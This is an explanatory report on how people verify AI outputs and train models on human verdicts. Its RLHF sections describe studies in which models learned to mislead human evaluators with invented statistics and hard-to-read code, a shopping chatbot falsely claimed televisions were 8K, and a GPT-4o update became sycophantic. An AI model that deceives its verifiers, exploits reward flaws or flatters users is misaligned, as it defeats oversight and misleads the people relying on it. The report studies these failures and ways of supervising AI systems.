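If verifiers miss errors because errors are rare, planting more of them should help. Epping and colleagues tried this with 290 participants on DiagnosUs, an online platform where people compete for prizes by classifying medical images. A third of the images were test items, and participants learned the right answer after each one. The rest needed labels, and 20% of those showed cancerous cells. When 50% of the test items showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, participants missed fewer cancerous images among those that needed labels but raised more false alarms.

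Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers worked even better. With the ordinary mix of test items, the combined yes-or-no answers of nine people per image missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When participants instead estimated the chance that each cell was cancerous, their combined estimates were systematically too low for the cancerous ones. Epping and colleagues used the test items to correct for this, which cut the misses to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%.

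Test items can also make verifiers less willing to report errors if they show how rare errors are. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they received feedback after every item, probably because most of it confirmed that there was nothing to find. Other remedies have had little success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to raise the catch rate, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also raised false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did no better than having a second person read each scan.

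Using seeds to keep verifiers alert also conflicts with using them to measure the catch rate. Frequent seeds make errors more common, so verifiers will catch a larger share of them than they would in ordinary work. Rare seeds give a more realistic figure, but collecting enough results takes a long time. Evans and colleagues needed nine months to place 50 cancers among real scans, and each of the 14 radiologists saw only about eight of the test cases, too few to judge anyone individually.

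### Watching a system that is usually right

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in industrial control rooms. Engineers automate a process because the machine does it better than the operators, then ask the operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operators lose the skills they would need because they rarely use them. Watching well is also hard when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge drew on research into vigilance, or watching for rare events, which suggested that even highly motivated people can't stay alert for more than about half an hour.

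Someone who reviews a good model's labels all day is in a similar position. They get little practice at labelling, and their attention rarely makes a difference. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the classic vigilance experiments used brief signals, which a person could miss by looking away. A label stays on the screen until the verifier moves on, but the verifier can still look straight at it without thinking about it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked 60 people's attention during searches for rare and common targets. They concluded in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that wandering attention was the main reason people missed the rare ones.

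This explanation is compatible with a growing reluctance to report errors, but the two have different remedies. Asking verifiers for probabilities can reveal doubts they would otherwise have dismissed, but it can't recover errors they never noticed. Shorter shifts or more varied work might help more with those. Pay could help too, but *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon finding that keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as the AI becomes more accurate. Supervisors then find fewer errors per hour of close attention, so each error costs more to catch.

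### Doctors who received flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025 that tested whether physicians with AI training would notice bad advice. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

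Reviewers who didn't know which advice each physician had received then scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases with flawed advice and 90.5% of cases with error-free advice.

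Only half of the first group's cases contained errors, so the errors probably reduced accuracy in those cases by more than the averages suggest. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Part of the gap may come from losing good advice in three cases. The trial does show that a course in evaluating AI output didn't prevent a large loss of accuracy when some of the advice was wrong.

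*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial from 2026 with 72 physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour based on the judgments of three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Errors were far more common in both trials than they would be with a good model in practice, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that physicians might be less alert to a mistake that came up once a month.

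### What a clean sample proves

When there are too many outputs to check, a project can check a random sample. Suppose the verifier examines n outputs and finds no errors. If a share p of all outputs is wrong and the verifier catches every error, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample, known as the 95% upper bound:

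(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If the project checks 300 outputs and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of its outputs are wrong. This holds only if the sample is random and the model and its task stay the same. Checking the 300 outputs with the lowest model confidence scores would not support the same conclusion about the rest.

The calculation also assumes that the verifier never misses an error. If the verifier catches a share c of errors, it finds an error in a share cp of the outputs, so the bound becomes 3/(cn). At a catch rate of 44%, the bound after 300 clean checks rises from 1% to about 2.3%, and the project would need about 680 clean checks to get it back to 1%. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the verifier will also flag about 30 of every 300 correct outputs, and someone has to investigate each one before the project can call the sample clean.

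The catch rate in this formula is an estimate, often based on only a few seeded errors. If a verifier catches 11 of 26 seeded errors, the true catch rate for errors of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 61%. The bound after 300 clean checks would then be between 1.6% and 3.8%, and a cautious project would use the higher figure. If natural errors are harder to spot than the seeded ones, even 3.8% is too low.

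Sampling is therefore much better at showing that ordinary errors are uncommon than at ruling out rare, dangerous ones. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one output in 10,000 contains a dangerous mistake, a perfect verifier would have to check about 30,000 outputs and find none. A verifier who catches 44% of mistakes would have to check about 68,000 and find none.

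## Training a model on human verdicts

When developers train a model on human verdicts, each wrong answer that a verifier approves makes the model a little more likely to give similar answers. The size of this effect depends on how training turns verdicts into rewards and how strongly it optimizes the model for high rewards.

### From preferences to rewards

In RLHF, the reward model has to turn verdicts such as "A is better than B" into a number for each answer. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for two answers to the same request, then

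P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. It equals 50% when the rewards are the same and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Rearranging it gives the reward gap that matches any level of preference:

r(A) − r(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

If 75% of verifiers prefer A, the odds are 3 to 1 and the reward gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. The probabilities depend only on reward gaps, so adding the same amount to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged.

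The reward model learns from individual verdicts, not from the 75% figure itself. Each verdict adds a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. With a gap of 1.10, the penalty is 0.29 when someone picks A and 1.39 when someone picks B. If three-quarters of people pick A, this gap gives the lowest average penalty, so training converges on it.

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model this way. A contractor who ranked nine answers supplied 36 closely related comparisons. When the team shuffled these together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted, so they had it process all the comparisons from each ranking together.

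The formula doesn't include correctness. If 60% of verifiers prefer a wrong answer to the right one, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Collecting ten times as many verdicts from similar people would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the usual assumption is that one answer has a fixed chance of beating another and that disagreement between raters is noise around that chance. Under this assumption, random slips do little harm. If every verifier prefers the right answer but one in ten clicks the wrong button, the right answer still wins 90% of comparisons, a lead of 2.20 in log-odds. But a mistake that most verifiers share puts the wrong answer ahead.

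### Comparisons, scores and steps

Comparisons are popular partly because people don't need to use a rating scale the same way. One verifier's 5 out of 7 may be another's 6, but both can say which of two answers is better. Comparisons and ratings can also give different results. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people chose A over B but gave B the higher rating.

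Verifiers often disagree about comparisons. InstructGPT contractors who had supplied no training data agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than those who had supplied it. People don't always agree with themselves either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They kept 73.9% of their strong preferences but only 58.6% of their slight ones, so the project used only the strong ones to test its models.

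Ghafouri and colleagues argue that much of this inconsistency isn't random noise. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and the average rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some people may have had no real opinion and answered only because the form required it. They accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Checking for consistency can't reveal every problem, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look reliable even if the developer meant something else.

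A comparison or a score covers a whole answer, so if a long solution to a mathematics problem contains one mistake, the reward model has to learn to locate it from many such verdicts. Step-by-step verdicts show where the mistake is. The best-known collection is PRM800K, which OpenAI researchers released in 2023 and described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People marked the steps of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first negative step. The training set had about 800,000 of these labels, on 75,000 solutions.

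The reward model learned to predict the probability that each step was right, and the team multiplied these probabilities to score a solution. A solution with ten steps, each 95% likely to be right, would score about 0.60.

Before joining the main part of the project, verifiers labelled 30 test questions and had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. They then worked mostly on solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, so the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

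Lightman and colleagues tested the reward models by having each one pick the best of 100 solutions to recent science and mathematics exam questions. The model trained on whether each step was right picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained only on whether the final answer was right. The two models' training data differed in other ways, so the team also ran a matched comparison on smaller models, using the large reward model's verdicts in place of human ones. Training on steps again produced better results.

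These models are now old, and mathematics suits step-by-step checking unusually well because a step is usually either valid or not. *PRO-Step* (2026) applied step-by-step checking to a system that searches for documents and reasons about what it finds. The research team agreed with a labelling model's verdicts on 84% of steps. In an audit by frontier models, agreement was high on final answers (a kappa of 0.82), moderate on searches (0.52), and barely above chance on reasoning steps (0.12), which were judged on whether they added anything new and useful.

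### How training enlarges an error

Even a small reward gap, such as 0.41, can have a large effect if training favours high-reward answers strongly enough. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives how training acts on such gaps. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward answers, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

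Suppose that before training, a model gives a particular wrong answer 10% of the time and the right answer otherwise, and that 60% of verifiers prefer the wrong one. Training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5 to the power of β. The model then gives the wrong answer 14% of the time when β is 1, 46% when β is 5 and 86% when β is 10, which is well above the 60% of verifiers who prefer it. The effect is much weaker if the model almost never gives the wrong answer before training.

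Errors can also come from the reward model itself. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the reward model learns from an earlier model's answers. As training changes the model, its answers become unlike those the reward model learned from, and the reward model may score them inaccurately even if people would judge them accurately.

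Training can teach a model to exploit even verifiers who judge most outputs correctly. Suppose 70% of a model's outputs are correct, 25% are wrong in a way that verifiers usually notice, and 5% are wrong but convincing. Training then makes most of the noticeable errors (20 of the 25 percentage points) convincing without correcting them.

| Type of output | Verifiers accept | Share before training | Accepted before | Share after training | Accepted after |
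|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 70% | 63% | 70% | 63% |
| Detectably wrong | 10% | 25% | 2.5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Convincingly wrong | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Total | | 100% | 70% | 100% | 86% |

The approval rate rises from 70% to 86%, although the model is no more accurate. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 10% to 27%. The verifiers judge each type of output exactly as before, but the share of wrong outputs they catch falls from 77% to 23%, so a catch rate measured before training may be far higher than the rate afterwards.

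In this example, correcting a detectably wrong output raises its chance of approval from 10% to 90%, and so does making it convincing. Both changes earn the same reward, so training will favour whichever is easier for the model to learn.

### An experiment with human verifiers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in practice. People judged the outputs of small language models on two tasks, before and after RLHF.

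In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

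Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One had learned from human verdicts on this kind of task, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, there weren't enough human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with an evaluator's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators' verdicts.

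| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

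The last row covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the result isn't just due to a change in which questions the model got right. The evaluators didn't put less effort into checking the trained model either. They used the full three minutes on the questions, and for programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

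After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often when defending a wrong answer. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. One program passed all four tests its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the true reward, which they gave only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. On the question-answering task, better arguments earned the model no extra reward, and evaluators often said they were unsure. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused most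 of the misleading behaviour.

### Objections to the experiment

The models in this experiment are about three years old, but the way they were trained is a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering model had seen only the start of each passage during training. In about 86% to 88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model hadn't seen the passages at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

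Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but went back to shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Wen's team replied that they limited the information by design, because real verifiers often can't check a long source in the time they have. That reasonably describes many verifiers, but a reward with no access to the passage is an extreme case, and the original paper presented its training as standard RLHF. The question-answering result is better evidence of what happens when the reward can't reflect whether an answer is true than of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people.

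The programming result holds up somewhat better. Training truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But most descriptions were complete, and the reward did depend on running the program. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model or repeat any human evaluations. They accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

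Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found the same pattern in a setting where the model had the information it needed. Their chatbot could see every product's features, but the shoppers it advised had to rely on what it told them. Another language model played the shopper and rated the advice. A good purchase scored up to 1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. During training, satisfaction rose but the average score fell below zero, so shoppers would have done better on average to buy nothing. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

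This experiment shows that a model with access to the truth can still learn to misstate it when the verdict comes before the consequences. Because the shoppers were simulated, it can't show how often people would believe such claims.

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Verifiers may also reward a model for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. To see whether existing reward models encourage it, Shapira and colleagues added incorrect hints to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake.

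Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The effect of training therefore depends on which kind of response gets the higher reward for a given prompt.

A verifier may prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken belief in the prompt, either because agreement feels more supportive or because they share the belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, but they haven't tested this. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chatbot are judging answers to their own prompts.

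OpenAI added those verdicts as a reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't report an experiment that separated the causes.

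The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial users had responded well.

The user trial was a weak check for sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts, the same kind that OpenAI had added to training. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

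Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems in areas such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to expert testers. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. These responses are sensible, but OpenAI published them within days of the failure, before it had evidence that they worked.

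### Collecting fresh verdicts

One remedy is to keep collecting verdicts as the model changes. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, although most of their comparisons came from models that hadn't yet been through reinforcement learning. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf and Kirk, 2025) tested repeated retraining on a controlled benchmark. Models exploited flaws in the reward less over successive rounds, but each round brought a smaller improvement than the last.

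Developers can also reweight old verdicts as the model changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* gives more weight to the judged answers that most resemble the model's current outputs. This made the reward model more accurate on those outputs without new data.

Both methods correct a reward model that no longer predicts people's verdicts, but neither helps when those verdicts are wrong. In the example with convincingly wrong outputs, the same verifiers would still accept 90% of them in every round, and a reward model that predicted the verdicts perfectly would learn to reward those outputs.

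### Giving verifiers more time

Longer review addresses the verifiers' own mistakes. Suppose extra time reduces the share of convincing errors they accept from 90% to 50%. If training then replaced obvious errors with convincing ones in 20% of all outputs, approval would rise by 8 percentage points instead of 16. The incentive to make errors convincing would be half as large, but it would remain as long as convincing errors pass more often than obvious ones.

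There is little direct evidence that longer review helps. Wen and colleagues didn't vary their time limits. Their task-specific reward model learned from people who had judged arguments without a time limit, and the model trained with it still misled evaluators. But those people hadn't seen the full passages, so extra time couldn't have given them all the evidence they needed. Verifiers may need better access to the evidence, or AI help in finding flaws, more than extra time. Where a task allows it, developers can also replace the human verdict with an automatic test.

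### Penalising errors that come to light later

Liang and colleagues had the simulated shopper rate the advice after learning how the purchase turned out. Once the shopper chose a product, a language model simulated the outcome, such as discovering that the television wasn't 8K. With these later ratings, satisfaction and the true score rose together. In a separate study with human participants, the chatbot trained this way also led to better purchases and higher satisfaction than the one trained on immediate ratings.

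The simulated outcomes don't need to be perfect. They come from the product's actual features, not the chatbot's description, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. This method is harder to use for advice whose results take years to appear or can't be reasonably simulated.

Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing one known error, agreeing with a false belief. In the earlier example with a reward gap of 0.41, subtracting 0.41 from the wrong answer's reward would cancel the verifiers' bias, and the model would give that answer 10% of the time, as it did before training. They proved that their penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the result as little as possible. They didn't test it, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Their penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to know that the belief is false, and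 a model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Developers could also audit accepted outputs and penalise the model for any errors they find. Suppose approval earns 1 point and audits find one in ten of the wrong outputs that verifiers accepted. The penalty then has to be at least 10 points, or wrong outputs that verifiers accept will still gain points on average. If the audits also wrongly condemn 1% of correct outputs, a 10-point penalty takes an average of 0.1 points from each correct output. If audits never find some kinds of error, no penalty will discourage the model from making them.

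## Giving verifiers AI help

People miss errors because they lack time, knowledge or evidence, and an AI system can partly make up for each. Researchers call this scalable oversight when the aim is to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot judge reliably unaided. The help can also lead a verifier to the wrong verdict, so its form matters. The table shows four forms.

| Form of help | What the verifier sees | What the verifier does |
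|---|---|---|
| Evidence retrieval | The output, with search results and quotations that bear on it | Decides whether the quotations support the output |
| Written critique | The output, with a model's list of possible faults | Confirms or dismisses each fault and looks for others |
| Debate | Two models arguing for opposite answers | Decides which answer is right |
| Structured questioning | A claim, and the model's replies to requests for particular details | Chooses what to ask for, then checks the reply against a record or by calculation |

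### Giving people the cases the AI is unsure about

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini model was accurate. The team had 1,918 such sentences, each with a reference label from high-quality human raters.

In one study, an AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a label. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common label. The AI's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave this label.

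The AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences. People who did their own research were right on 75.1% individually, and on 80.6% when several of them voted. Replacing all the AI's labels with human ones would therefore have made the results worse. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human vote was right 71.3% of the time.

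Jain and colleagues therefore kept the AI's label when the AI's confidence was above 62% and used the human vote for the rest. They later repeated the human rating with search results and quotations from the AI rater on screen, and the accuracy of the human vote on the 280 sentences rose to 84.5%.

| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| The AI rater | 87.7% |
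| The AI rater when confident, unaided people otherwise | 89.3% |
| The AI rater when confident, people with evidence otherwise | 91.3% |

This division of labour worked because the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy well, and because people had less trouble with the sentences that were hard for the AI. It does not catch mistakes the AI makes confidently. These figures imply that the AI rater mislabelled about 125 of the sentences that no person saw, which is roughly three-quarters of the errors left in the best arrangement.

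The gains may also be slightly overstated. The team chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best performers on these same sentences. People from earlier rounds could take part in the round with evidence, so some participants had more practice. In a later round, practised participants without any help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, even with fewer votes per sentence.

### Why quotations worked better than a label and an explanation

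Before settling on quotations, Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI rater's work. On the low-confidence sentences, people who saw search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, significantly more often than the unaided group. No other form of help improved accuracy significantly. This included the full output, which contained the same quotations along with the AI's reasoning and label.

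This is because the effect of the help depended on whether the AI's label was right. When it was right, quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, people scored 64.0% with quotations and 61.5% unaided, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing the reasoning and label together raised accuracy to between 84% and 86% when the AI was right, but lowered it significantly below the unaided level when the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the harm cancelled the benefit.

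A verifier who sees a quotation instead of a label can draw their own conclusion. If the AI finds a good source but misreads it, a person who sees only the source may still read it correctly.

Earlier research had found the same problem with explanations. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reviews studies in which people and AI were about equally accurate. Explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions, whether those were right or wrong, and when the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have with no AI. But the paper argues that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes the AI's answer easy enough to check.

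One proposed remedy for over-reliance on AI is to show people an argument for each side. Si, Goyal and colleagues tested this with fact-checkers in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). Seeing both arguments made people less likely to accept the AI's mistakes, but also less likely to accept its correct answers.

Evidence helps only if people read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to check claims using an AI system's verdict, its stated certainty and two source documents they could click to open. Participants named the documents as their most useful source of information whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the documents less when the screen also showed a written explanation, and people who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations. These findings reflect what people said was useful, which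 is weaker evidence than a measured gain in accuracy. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, the sources were links to outside pages, and people opened any of them only 22% to 28% of the time. Showing the quotation on the screen, as Jain's team did, means people don't have to open a link to see it.

The best form of help can also change as verifiers improve. By Jain's last round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the low-confidence sentences, and showing people the AI's reasoning, label and confidence now made them significantly less accurate than giving them no help. A team that tests its assistant only on new recruits could keep a tool that makes its experienced staff less accurate.

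### Critiques and invented bugs

A critique names a specific fault, so the verifier only has to confirm it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained early OpenAI models to criticise short summaries. One summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more faults than people working alone. The team also commissioned deliberately misleading summaries, and people with critiques found the intended faults 50% more often.

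Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but they were also better at criticizing them. The models sometimes appeared to have relevant knowledge about an answer that they left out of their critiques. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap between detecting a flaw and describing it closed as models grew.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the method to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that commented on passages of a program. One program was supposed to open files only in the folder "/safedir", and it checked this by testing whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT commented that a folder with a similar name could pass the test. For example, a path in "/safedir-old" begins the same way.

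To train CriticGPT, contractors added subtle bugs to model-written programs and described each bug. They then ranked several critiques of each altered program. Because they knew what was wrong, they could tell which critiques had caught it, even when they would have struggled to judge a critique of an unfamiliar program.

The human reviewers in the comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. On naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to people making fewer comments, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries.

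CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques tended to include more real bugs and more invented ones. The team controlled this trade-off by sampling 28 times per program and choosing the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of passages commented on

Suppose a critique with two comments has a score of 1.0, one with six comments has a score of 0.4, and each comment adds λ to the total. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 1.0, so the short critique ranks higher. If λ is 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.6, so the long one ranks higher. A higher λ should raise the verifier's catch rate, but it also gives them more false reports to dismiss, and any they believe will add to the false alarms.

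When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted comments and seldom added any, so they contributed mainly by filtering. Both experiments used models far weaker than today's, and the catch rates are now only of historical interest. The trade-off between catching more bugs and inventing more still applies to any critic that can raise its catch rate by reporting more.

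### Telling correction from persuasion

A verifier who changes a verdict after reading an AI's reasons may have recognized a mistake or been persuaded to abandon a correct judgment. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, annotators first judged recordings of an agent's work on websites without seeing the AI verifier's view, then saw its verdict and scores and said whether they agreed. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, nearly all from success to failure.

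The paper attributes these changes to failures that the annotators had missed. That is plausible, since the only sign of a failure may be one screenshot in a long recording. The paper's evidence is that agreement with the AI verifier rose from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63, but anchoring could also explain this, as with suggested labels. The AI verifier may have been too strict, since it rejected 31% of the runs that the human reference labels counted as successes.

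Suppose people get 70 of 100 verdicts right and then change 17 after reading the AI's reasons. If 13 changes go from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong, they end with 79 right. If those numbers are reversed, they end with 61. To tell which happened, a team needs to check the verdicts against a source other than the AI verifier, such as a restaurant's record of whether a booking exists.

The team can also insert wrong AI verdicts with convincing reasons and count how many people adopt them. Asking annotators to identify the screenshot that changed their minds also helps, because someone who has not read the AI's argument can then judge whether the screenshot shows a failure.

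AI help that moves people towards the truth can still work by persuasion. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that conversations with an AI corrected people's beliefs about particular claims but gave them no lasting ability to judge claims for themselves. Those people would have had little defence against an AI that argued for something false.

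### Testing help on questions with known answers

These tests all need someone who knows the right answer, but the goal is to supervise AI on questions that nobody can yet answer. Sandwiching is a way to practice for that situation. Researchers choose tasks that experts can do but that neither non-experts nor the model can do reliably alone. Non-experts then attempt the tasks with the model's help. The experts take no part until the end, when researchers use their answers to score the results. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability falls between that of the non-experts and the experts.

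Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early version with two sets of questions, one testing knowledge of academic subjects and the other testing comprehension of long passages under a time limit. Participants could discuss the questions with an unreliable chatbot, and they did substantially better with its help than either they or the chatbot did alone.

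Simply talking to a model can therefore lead to better answers than accepting its first one. The chatbot made mistakes but wasn't trying to defend them, so the same method might fail on a model that deliberately argues for a wrong answer.

### Two AIs arguing before a human judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for that harder case. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides which answer is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

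*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a human judge hears from one adviser instead of two debaters. The debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Judges were more accurate with debate. When skilled human debaters replaced AI ones, accuracy rose in debates but fell in consultancies. A skilled adviser can defend a wrong answer well, and a consultancy has no opponent to point out what the adviser has left out.

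In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate hidden texts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that these debates also helped weaker judges and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results.

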